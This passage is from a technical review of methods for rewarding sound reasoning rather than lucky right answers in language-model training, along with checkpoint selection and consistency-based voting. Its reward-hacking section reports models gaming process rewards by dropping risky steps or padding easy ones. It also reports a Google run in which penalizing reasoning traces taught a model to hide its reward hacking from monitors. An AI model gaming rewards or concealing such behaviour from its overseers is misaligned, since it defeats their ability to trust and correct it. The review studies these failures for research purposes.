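With λ = 1, this happens as soon as sound attempts outnumber wrong ones.

"Early" and "late" therefore describe the model's progress on one problem, not how far the training run has gone. A hard problem can still be at the early stage when training ends. If a group has two flawed positives, six wrong answers and no sound attempt, each flawed positive gets an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces it strongly. If a group has four sound attempts and four flawed positives, an ordinary outcome-trained model learns nothing from it, because every reward is the same. With FAPO's penalty, the sound attempts get an advantage of +1 and the flawed positives get −1.

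Ding and colleagues also argue that once ρ passes 3, the penalty makes updates more cautious by raising the standard deviation of the rewards. In the late group, where ρ is 5, this holds only for the wrong attempt, whose advantage moves toward zero, from −2.65 to −2.12. The penalty also lowers the mean reward, so the advantage of a sound attempt rises from 0.38 to 0.71.

The default also seems to encourage flawed positives for too long before penalizing them. In tests on the seven-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 without a penalty, 34.6 when the switch to a penalty came at two sound attempts per wrong one, 36.8 at one to one, and 39.6 at one to two. Under the formula above, the best setting corresponds to a reward of −1/3 for a flawed positive. These results support penalizing flawed positives, but the comparison didn't include the constant penalty from the first trial, so it doesn't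 show how much encouragement is useful, if any.

### What the penalty achieved

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with and without the penalty. Qwen3-32B then judged the reasoning behind the right answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
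| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Accuracy also rose from 28.6% to 33.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, though the training data contained only mathematics. The detector added less than 20% to the training time.

Unlike the accuracy gains, the fall in flawed answers was measured using a model, Qwen3-32B, to judge the reasoning. Qwen3-32B had also labelled the detector's training data, so if it fails to detect a kind of error, the detector probably does too, and the final count would leave that error out. The researchers therefore read 20 correct answers from each model on each benchmark themselves. They found flaws in 15 of the 60 from the outcome-trained model and 9 of the 60 from the FAPO model, which agrees with the direction of Qwen3-32B's results, though the sample is small.

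Results were weakest on GPQA, where about four in ten correct answers still had flawed reasoning after training with the penalty. GPQA's questions are multiple-choice, which makes guessing easier. The penalty was learned on mathematics problems with numerical answers and seems to have transferred only slightly to science questions with four options.

### Dropping attempts whose steps and answers disagree

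FAPO changes the reward. Chenlu Ye, Zhou Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness: Harmonizing Process and Outcome Rewards through RL Training*, left the reward alone and changed which attempts training uses. (The paper on C2RM has the same main title but is a different work.) Their method is called PROF, for Process Consistency Filter, and works in four steps:

1. The policy model writes more attempts than training needs, and a program checks the answers.
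2. A process reward model scores every step, and PROF averages the scores over each attempt. It marks down attempts that have only one step or a great many.
3. PROF separates right answers from wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep, as close to half and half as the group allows.
4. It keeps the right answers with the highest step scores. From the wrong answers, it keeps either the ones with the lowest step scores or a random selection.

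Suppose PROF has to keep four of eight attempts. Five have right answers, with average step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and three have wrong answers, with scores of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30. PROF keeps the two highest-scoring attempts with right answers (0.95 and 0.90). If it also ranks the attempts with wrong answers, it keeps the two lowest-scoring ones (0.50 and 0.30) and drops the one that scored 0.80. That attempt probably consists mostly of good steps with one slip, and a negative advantage would discourage the good steps too.

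The filter is better than chance at removing flawed positives, though not by a wide margin. Claude found flaws in 26% of the right-answer solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote before training. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. Filtering by step score therefore reduced the flawed share from 26% to about 18%.

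Even so, training with PROF gave better results than ordinary GRPO. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended reward" means adding the average step score to the outcome reward instead of using that score as a filter.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF, ranking right answers only | PROF, ranking both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
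| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

PROF generates and scores extra attempts, so each update takes more compute. Chenlu Ye and colleagues therefore compared it with GRPO at equal estimated compute for the seven-billion-parameter model, and PROF was still almost two points better. The gain was largest on problems the model had never solved before training. Filtering both groups at random was only slightly better than GRPO, so the step scores contribute something beyond a balanced sample.

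Most of the benefit came from ranking the correct answers. Ranking the incorrect ones too helped the larger Qwen model but made the Llama model perform worse than plain GRPO. The Qwen team trained the process reward model on Qwen solutions, so it may have scored Llama's unusual mistakes incorrectly. With a weaker process reward model of 1.5 billion parameters, the larger Qwen model still reached 51.0%, compared with 51.7% with the usual one.

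The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. In an audit by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6% of the PROF model's right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for GRPO. In another test, which continued solutions from each step eight times, PROF's steps led to right answers more often, by 9 to 37 percentage points depending on the benchmark. But this Monte Carlo estimation doesn't test whether a step is valid.

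### Grading against a rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one for each training problem, with criteria aimed at known types of flaw. A rubric might require the solution to check that a divisor isn't zero, or to prove a general rule instead of testing a few cases. The criteria had to allow any valid method. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer differed from the reference answer.

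Gemini then graded a varied set of solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10. The Rubric Reward Model, which has four billion parameters, learned to reproduce those grades, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded grades close to Gemini's. During policy training, it graded each attempt using the problem and its rubric, and that grade served as the reward. Writing the rubrics took one Gemini call per problem, whereas scoring every step with Gemini would have taken about 200.

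Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems with either this rubric reward or an outcome reward. On the 2024 AIME, the rubric-trained model found at least one sound solution within 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for the outcome-trained model. The gap between this score and the ordinary one shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points but remained large, so many unsound solutions still reached right answers.

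The kinds of flaw changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes. These errors are milder than miracle steps, so the tradeoff seems worthwhile. Longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass the soundness check, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

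The reward model was trained on Gemini's grades, and Gemini also judged the final solutions, so the policy could have learned to produce solutions that Gemini in particular rates highly. The researchers compared Gemini's judgements with human ones and found no preference for the rubric-trained model, which reduces this worry. They didn't test Gemini as a grader without rubrics, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics and how much from a strong teacher. The reward model also stayed fixed while the policy trained, so it may undervalue good solutions unlike those in its own training data.

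### Do outcome rewards already improve reasoning?

All these methods assume that checking answers alone isn't enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training with answer checks alone improves reasoning more than it appears to. Reinforcement learning improves a model's first attempt, but the original model often catches up on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer, when *K* is large. The paper was responding to Yue and others, who had concluded from this that training only makes existing solutions more likely and adds no new ability.

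Wen and colleagues reply that the original model catches up partly through flawed positives. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If *D* of *G* attempts meet this standard, it is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

Suppose four of eight attempts have the right answer, but only two of those four have sound reasoning. The ordinary measure for two attempts gives 79%, and the stricter one gives 46%.

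One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each trace several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure at every *K* up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the original model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition problems, and DAPO-Qwen-32B showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

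Wen and colleagues also offer a proof. Let *p* be the share of traces that are sound, *a* the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, *b* the same chance for an unsound trace, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

- sound traces: (1 − p)(a − b) / σ
- unsound traces: −p(a − b) / σ

Training favours sound traces on average if they are more likely than unsound ones to reach the right answer. For example, suppose half the traces are sound, and 90% of the sound traces and 30% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. The average advantage (reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) is then +0.61 for sound traces and −0.61 for unsound ones.

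But "unsound traces" here includes those with wrong answers, which account for the negative average. In the same example, an unsound trace with the right answer gets an advantage of +0.82, the same as a sound trace with the right answer. The proof is therefore compatible with everything Ding and colleagues object to, since training can improve reasoning overall while reinforcing every flawed positive.

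In theory, flawed positives should become rarer as *p* rises. If *p* rises to 0.8 while *a* and *b* stay the same, the flawed share of right answers falls from 25% to 8%. Audits of Qwen2.5-Math-7B have produced conflicting results. In the PROF study, Claude found flaws in 26% of right answers before training and 8% after ordinary GRPO, which fits the prediction well. Ding and colleagues found that the share stayed near 30% throughout. These results can't settle the question because the studies used different judges and training problems, and the PROF figures before and after training may not cover the same problems.

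Wen and colleagues' training run supports both sides. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder problems, accuracy rose faster than soundness. The researchers call the improvement slow and want methods that speed it up. They also acknowledge that *a* may not always exceed *b*. For instance, a bias from pretraining may happen to produce correct answers, and training would then reinforce that bias.

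Much of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Wen and colleagues find that outcome-trained models reason better than untrained ones, which is compatible with the further improvement over outcome training found in the studies of FAPO, PROF and rubric rewards. The rubric-trained model's large lead on the 2024 AIME is the strongest evidence that outcome rewards leave a lot of sound reasoning unlearned, at least in a small model.

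### When training rewards the appearance of good reasoning

A filter that works on finished solutions can fail once a model trains against it. Ding and colleagues tried a reward equal to the share of steps that came before the first detected error. A five-step solution with its first error at step 4 earns 3/5. A model can raise its score by fixing step 4 or by leaving out any step it might get wrong. The policy model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about, even though the reward was supposed to prevent missing steps. Its accuracy rose faster at first than with an outcome reward, then stalled.

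The blended reward in the PROF experiments failed in the opposite direction. Because it averaged the scores of all steps, the policy could raise its reward by adding easy steps. Responses grew uncontrollably long, with wordy, repetitive steps, and the model's outputs became much less varied. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO for all three models.

PROF itself was more stable with the same process reward model. A high step score can get a right answer into the training batch, but it can't raise the answer's reward above 1 or make up for a wrong answer. The model still has some incentive to write steps that score well, because training reinforces those attempts, but the incentive is weaker. Lowering the scores of attempts with too many steps also blocks the easiest way to exploit the process reward model.

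FAPO creates a similar incentive to hide flaws. A model that guesses an answer can avoid the penalty either by deriving the answer properly or by writing a flawed derivation that the detector accepts. The manual check of 60 answers is some evidence against widespread hiding, but a larger check would provide stronger evidence.

An accident at Google shows how a model can learn to hide reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions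 that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the traces would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

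Penalizing shortcuts differs from penalizing mathematical errors because a shortcut leaves evidence in the solution even if the trace doesn't mention it, whereas a mathematical trace is itself what is being inspected. A model that stops writing "4 × 15 = 50" has removed a real error from its working, but it may still be guessing after it stops writing "I'll guess 40". A penalty on the trace can therefore make the steps more valid while making the trace a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Developers who want to monitor a model's intentions through its reasoning have a reason not to penalize the trace, even if doing so raises accuracy.

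### Trajectories that include tool calls

An agent's trajectory alternates between the model's turns and the results of tools such as search engines, so an agent has more ways to reach a right answer through unsound steps. Suppose an agent has to look up the price of a ticket before it works out the four friends' change. It can search, find that a ticket is 15 euros, and calculate the change as 40 euros. It can also skip the search, assume a price of 15 euros, and give the same answer. An answer check accepts both trajectories, but training on the second teaches the agent to invent facts it could have looked up.

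*WebWatcher* (2025), which describes a research agent that works with images and text, filters trajectories in three stages. The first keeps trajectories with the right final answer, the second uses a language model to check whether the intermediate steps are consistent, and the third removes trajectories with too few tool calls. A minimum number of calls would catch an agent that skipped its search, but an agent could still meet the minimum with useless calls, such as searches whose results it ignores.

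ClawTrack instead applies a threshold to a score for the process, so a trajectory with the right result can still fail. The threshold's effect depends on how the score combines the steps. If the score is an average, one invented fact barely lowers it in a long trajectory. Nine steps with a score of 0.95 and one with 0.10 average 0.865, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. A rule based on the lowest step score would reject this trajectory, but it would also reject many good trajectories in which a single step was scored too low by mistake.

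Discarding a whole trajectory for one bad turn is wasteful when an agent has taken dozens of turns. Iris masks single turns instead. In supervised fine-tuning, masking means that a turn stays in the text the model reads but doesn't count as something to imitate. The training loss becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log pₜ / Σₜ mₜ

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to token *t*, and mₜ is 1 for tokens to learn from and 0 for masked ones. Developers commonly mask the output of tools in the same way, since the model shouldn't learn to write search results itself. If the ticket agent misspells its first search and corrects it in the second, masking the first turn teaches the correction without the misspelling. The method depends on finding the right turn to mask. An undetected false claim stays in the loss, and later turns that rely on a masked claim may still need masking too.

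RSI-Dojo (November 2026) compared filtering trajectories by behaviour with filtering them by outcome in an ablation. The behaviour filter alone scored 30.66, the outcome filter alone scored 26.13, and using both scored higher than either. This would make sense if the two filters remove different trajectories, since an outcome filter can't detect a lucky guess and a behaviour filter can pass careful work that ends in the wrong answer. With only one ablation, the behaviour filter's 4.5-point lead may not carry over to other tasks.

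Methods like FAPO are still largely untested on agents. Ding and colleagues expect flawed processes to be a bigger problem in agent tasks than in mathematics, but they trained only on mathematics problems.

### Why some failures stay in the data

Removing every failed attempt would make all the rewards in a GRPO group equal, so the group would produce no update. PROF therefore keeps nearly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the rewards vary as much as possible.

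Chenlu Ye and colleagues also tested a version that ranked correct and incorrect attempts together instead of separately. It removed too many incorrect attempts, probably because many of them contain several good steps and so have high average scores. This version performed worst of the filtering methods they compared, so a filter can do harm by removing too many failures as well as by keeping flawed successes.

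In supervised fine-tuning, a failed attempt is useful only if parts of it are worth imitating. For example, an agent might find the right documents and read them correctly, then make an arithmetic error in its last turn. Masking the error during training lets the model still learn from the correct steps. Dropping every failed attempt would lose those steps and bias the data towards easy tasks.

Repaired mistakes are also valuable as examples of how to recover from setbacks, such as when an agent notices a failed search and tries different words. However well an agent plans, some tools will return errors, some searches will find nothing and some pages will change. If its training data contain only trajectories without setbacks, it has no examples of how to respond.

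There is less reason to keep solutions with corrected mistakes in mathematics, where the mistakes are all the model's own. Ding and colleagues regard a solution that depends on lengthy self-correction as a kind of flawed positive, useful early in training but less desirable once the model can solve the problem directly. In their experiments, both the FAPO model and the outcome-trained model relied on self-correction at first. The FAPO model later shifted to shorter solutions that were correct from the start, and its accuracy kept improving.

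## Can agreement pick out a reliable checkpoint?

Developers save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and usually keep only one. They can choose it by a vote among the checkpoints, much as self-consistency chooses an answer by a vote among samples. Related methods check for agreement within a single trace by testing whether different intermediate points lead to the same answer.

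Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the choice of checkpoint matters. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics or commonsense questions and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. Across 75 training runs, the median gap between the best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points, and the best checkpoint beat the last by an average of 0.97 points. The gap can be far larger in reinforcement learning, where models trained on their own majority votes peaked partway through training and then collapsed.

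Developers usually choose a checkpoint by testing every saved version of the model on validation problems, which have known answers and aren't used for training or final testing. This takes labels that they could otherwise train on. It also takes computation, since a run with 11 saved versions and 305 validation problems needs 3,355 answers. Comparing validation loss takes less computation because it needs no new answers. The loss is low when a version assigns high probability to the tokens of the reference solutions, but a version can become better at solving problems while assigning less probability to the wording of a particular solution.

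### A vote among saved versions

Checkpoint agreement replaces the answer key with the most common answer among the versions. If aₜ(x) is the answer of version *t* to question *x*, and a*(x) is the most common answer to that question, the score of version *t* on a set of *n* questions is

score(t) = (1/n) Σₓ 1[aₜ(x) = a*(x)]

The developer keeps the version with the highest score. Suppose there are four versions and five questions.

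| Question | Right answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| **Agreement** | | 3/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 | |
| **Accuracy** | | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | |

Agreement selects version 3, the most accurate version, even though the most common answer to question 5 is wrong. It ranks version 4 last, below the less accurate version 1, because version 4 gets no credit for being the only one to answer question 5 correctly.

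Chang and colleagues compared the selection methods on test questions they hadn't used to choose a checkpoint. The table shows the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each method and keeping the last checkpoint.

| Validation questions | Number | Labelled accuracy | Agreement | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 60 runs | 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| | 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
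| | 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| | 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| | 305–313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |
| Larger GSM8K set, 12 of the runs | 32 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| | 128 | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| | 512 | +0.27 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| | 1,024 | +0.35 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Commonsense, 12 new runs | 32 | −0.78 | −0.15 | −1.38 |
| | 1,024 | +0.09 | +0.12 | −0.96 |

(The row for 32 commonsense questions follows from the published gains between 32 and 1,024.)

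Agreement did about as well as labelled accuracy without needing labels, and both beat validation loss in the mathematics and commonsense runs. But neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which takes no extra work. With the full mathematics set, the 95% interval for the gain was −0.08 to +0.37 points for agreement and −0.33 to +0.35 points for labelled accuracy.

With only 32 questions, choosing by labelled accuracy did worse on average than not choosing. Each question is worth 3.1 points, nearly the whole gap between the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run, so one lucky guess can decide which checkpoint is chosen. Choosing by agreement lost less on the small mathematics and commonsense sets, possibly because it favours a typical checkpoint, which is seldom very bad.

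The same kind of luck inflates the apparent advantage of the best checkpoint. When Chang and colleagues chose the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half. When they chose by agreement, the differences were +0.28 and −0.03 points. A developer who picks a checkpoint on a benchmark and reports its score on the same benchmark will therefore overstate the gain, even if the choice used no labels.

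These runs were short and used only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also lowered the learning rate steadily, so the model changed less and less towards the end, which may have made the last checkpoint unusually hard to beat.

### When most versions are wrong

The agreement score differs from accuracy only on questions where the most common answer is wrong. If these make up a share *w* of the questions, then for any version

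agreement − accuracy = w × (m − r)

where *m* is the share of those questions on which the version gives the common wrong answer, and *r* is the share on which it gives the right one. In the example, *w* is 1/5. Version 3 shares the common mistake, so its agreement is 1/5 higher than its accuracy, while version 4's is 1/5 lower.

Now suppose version 4 had answered all five questions correctly. The most common answers would stay the same, so version 4 would score 4/5 and version 3 would still score 5/5. Selecting by agreement would reject the version that got every question right, because it had learned something the earlier ones hadn't. This is a particular risk when a model improves late in training, since most of the votes then come from versions saved before the improvement. Neighbouring versions also share nearly all their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

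Adding validation questions doesn't correct a wrong majority, just as adding samples doesn't in an ordinary vote. This may explain why labelled accuracy kept improving on the larger GSM8K set while agreement hardly improved, although four model configurations are too few to be sure.

Chang and colleagues didn't deliberately cause these failures to test their effect on agreement. In a breakdown of 81 runs by task, agreement beat the last version by 0.25 points on GSM8K but did no better on the harder MATH problems (−0.01). This difference is consistent with the majority being wrong more often on hard problems, but there were only 15 MATH runs and the interval was wide (−0.73 to +0.47).

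The worst case would be a self-training run that continues long after it collapses. If most of the checkpoints give the same answer to every problem, they agree with one another almost perfectly, and the vote selects one of them. A small set of labelled problems would expose the collapse immediately.

### Labels from past and present judgements

Agreement over time can also supply labels during training. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, used it to train generative reward models that choose between two responses. On each pass through the training data, the model judges a comparison eight times. A judgement counts as −1 if it prefers the first response and +1 if it prefers the second. The pseudo-label for pass *n* is

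ŷₙ = sign(average of the current judgements + average of the earlier pseudo-labels)

Suppose the previous pseudo-label was +1, and five of the eight current judgements prefer the first response, which counts as −1. The average judgement is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25. Adding this to the previous label gives 0.75, so the label stays at +1. The three judgements that match it receive a reward of 1 and the other five receive −1, even though those five are the current majority. If the sum is 0, every judgement receives a reward of 0.

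Under this formula, a unanimous history is almost impossible to overturn. Eight judgements against it only bring the sum to 0, so reversing the label takes at least one more pass. An early mistake can therefore persist for most of training. The benefit is stability, as with the fixed pseudo-labels that prevented collapse in longer self-training runs.

ConsistRM adds a bonus for agreement among the written reasons, called critiques. A separate model turns each critique into a vector, and the critiques most similar to the others receive an extra 0.1 if their verdicts match the pseudo-label. The table gives average scores over five preference benchmarks.

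| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority of current judgements | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current judgements and earlier labels | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| The same, with the bonus (ConsistRM) | 71.0 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM outperformed training on human labels by 1.2 and 1.0 points on the two models. For the larger model, this lead depended on the bonus for similar critiques, which Liang and colleagues didn't test with human labels. The bonus seems to help only when the earlier labels are used too. With the bonus but without those labels, the larger model scored 70.4, lower than before training. Rewarding similar critiques may reinforce a model's verdicts whether or not they are right. These results come from single runs, which are weak evidence for differences of about a point.

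The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% after 320 training steps. Most of the improvement came during the first pass, when there was little history to keep a label from changing. Removing the wrong labels and retraining didn't help; the average was 73.3, compared with 73.5 when they were included. This fits the finding that wrong pseudo-labels do little damage when the errors are scattered.

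The researchers used human labels to choose the training data, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. They removed every comparison on which all eight judgements matched the human preference. A developer without labels could instead remove all unanimous comparisons, but this would also discard those on which all eight judgements were wrong.

### Cutting a trace and regenerating the end

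Agreement among checkpoints compares different models, but agreement can also be measured with a single model by restarting it partway through a trace. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cuts each trace after 75% of its tokens, has the model regenerate the rest, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Unlike Monte Carlo step estimation, this needs no answer key.

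Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones for all five models tested, on all four benchmarks. The table gives the results for the largest model and for the one with the smallest difference on the science problems. It covers only problems that the model solved in some attempts but not others.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B, right answers | GPT-OSS-120B, wrong answers | Nemotron2-9B, right answers | Nemotron2-9B, wrong answers |
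|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% | 79.3% | 49.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 69.5% | 43.2% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 54.7% |

The method uses these differences to weight a vote. If an answer stays the same, it gets a weight of 1. If it changes, the old and new answers each get a smaller weight, which is 1/8 in the version that helped most on difficult problems. Suppose five traces end in 40, 40, 50, 50 and 50. Both 40s stay the same, but only one 50 does. The other two 50s change to 40 and 30. The totals are 2.125 for 40, 1.25 for 50 and 0.125 for 30, so 40 wins even though most of the original traces ended in 50.

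When only two answers are possible, changed pairs give each answer the same weight and cancel out. With enough samples, the right answer then wins if

p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

Here *p* is the share of samples with the right answer, and r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science problems, the threshold is about 25%, compared with 50% for an ordinary vote. Real problems have more possible answers, and Iwase and colleagues found that right answers come back less often on harder problems, so the advantage there is probably smaller.

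They also measured how often prefix consistency ranks a right solution above a wrong one to the same problem, where chance is 0.5. It scored between 0.54 and 0.80 and beat the other signals, including token confidence, in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Weighted voting typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to get almost all the benefit of a large vote. It helped little when a single sample was already nearly as accurate as the vote. For instance, Nemotron3-30B got 90.2% on AIME 2025 with one sample and 96.7% with an ordinary vote, and weighting made voting less efficient.

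(Jindal, Akuthota and colleagues (2026) use "prefix consistency" for a different method, PoLR. It groups the short openings of several traces by similarity and completes only those in the largest group, which saves computation but doesn't test whether a trace would reach its answer again.)

### Rewarding steady traces

The same test can provide a training reward. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to multiple-choice questions about images, where lucky guesses are common. In a preliminary experiment on geometry problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 12.0 points when the model had to write its own answer, but by only 5.6 points when it chose from options.

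Their method, Self-Consistency Sampling, cuts a trace partway through and has the model finish it several times. Each time, it adds a different amount of random noise to the image. If *N* continuations give *k* different answers, the trace earns an extra reward of

c × (N − k) / N

where *c* sets the strength of the reward. With four continuations, the answers B, B, B and B earn 0.75*c*, while B, B, C and D earn 0.25*c*. The formula adds this to the ordinary reward for a right answer but doesn't require the answer to be right, so a trace that leads steadily to a wrong option earns the full bonus too.

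The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with four reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Without the method | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8% | 65.5% | 7.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9% | 62.9% | 2.0 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3% | 63.0% | 1.7 |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 64.5% | 0.9 |

The 7.7-point gain is an outlier. RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other attempts, started with the lowest score, and its final score was only one point above GRPO's. With two other models, the gains under RLOO were 3.2 and 1.6 points. A gain of one to three points is more typical, and it required 38% more training time in the RLOO runs. Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest average score in each run, so luck may have inflated the scores on both sides of the comparison.

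CoVo, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, doesn't rewrite any part of the trace. It samples several traces for a problem and collects their final answers. At each intermediate point, it then calculates which of these answers the model considers most likely. Two measures describe a trace with *T* points, numbered from 0:

- Consistency: the share of points at which the trace's own final answer is the most likely
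- Volatility: the number of the last point at which another answer is more likely, divided by *T*

Suppose two traces both end in 40. At five successive points, the most likely answers are 50, 50, 40, 40 and 40 in the first trace, and 50, 40, 50, 30 and 40 in the second. The first trace is steadier, with a consistency of 0.6 and a volatility of 0.2. The second has a consistency of 0.4 and a volatility of 0.6.

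Zhang and colleagues found that right answers had much higher consistency and much lower volatility than wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, consistency averaged 0.82 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones, while volatility averaged 0.31 for right answers and 0.82 for wrong ones.

CoVo represents each trace as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds the arrows of all traces with the same final answer, and the reward is the length of the sum divided by the number of traces. For the two traces above, this gives 0.49, barely less than their average consistency of 0.50. The angles affect the reward only through their differences, so volatility has no effect when every trace in the group is equally volatile. In practice, the reward mostly measures consistency. CoVo also adds a bonus for less likely steps, to keep the traces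 varied.

Models trained with CoVo were about as accurate as those trained with true labels or majority votes. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with CoVo, 67.8% with majority voting, and 67.4% with GRPO and true labels. CoVo's lead over majority voting is two problems out of 500. The stronger argument for CoVo is that its reward kept identifying right answers during training, while the majority-vote reward became less reliable.

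### Steady answers and valid steps

Of these methods, only checkpoint agreement selects a model. The others select or reward a model's outputs, and most of the evidence for them concerns answers.

| Method | What is compared | What the result selects | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint agreement | Answers from different saved versions | A model | Answer accuracy |
| ConsistRM | Current and earlier verdicts, and the wording of critiques | Labels and critiques for training | Verdict accuracy |
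| Prefix consistency | An answer before and after regeneration | A final answer, by weighting traces | Answer accuracy |
| Self-Consistency Sampling | Answers from one intermediate point | Traces to reinforce | Answer accuracy, with an audit of reasoning |
| CoVo | The most likely answer at each point | Traces to reinforce | Answer accuracy |

Wang and colleagues audited 100 right answers from each of six benchmarks, both before and after training with Self-Consistency Sampling, by comparing the reasoning with published solutions. They found flawed reasoning behind 25.0% of right answers before training and 21.2% afterwards. On MathVision, the hardest benchmark for the model, the share fell from 64% to 56%. Using two language models as judges gave similar reductions.

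The reduction is small enough that it could be due to chance. The consistency reward may also not be the cause, because the comparison is with the model before any reinforcement learning rather than with one trained on an outcome reward alone. The audits of mathematics models suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce flawed reasoning too.

Whether regeneration exposes a bad step depends on where the trace is cut. In the ticket solution, "4 × 15 = 50; 100 − 50 = 40", the two errors cancel. If the cut comes just before the final 40, the model will probably subtract correctly and write 50, so the answer changes and the trace loses weight. If the cut comes after the 40, both errors are already in the text and the model is likely to repeat the answer. It can repeat a memorized answer wherever the cut falls. ConsistRM's bonus has a similar weakness, because eight critiques that all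 praise a response for the same invented reason are very similar.

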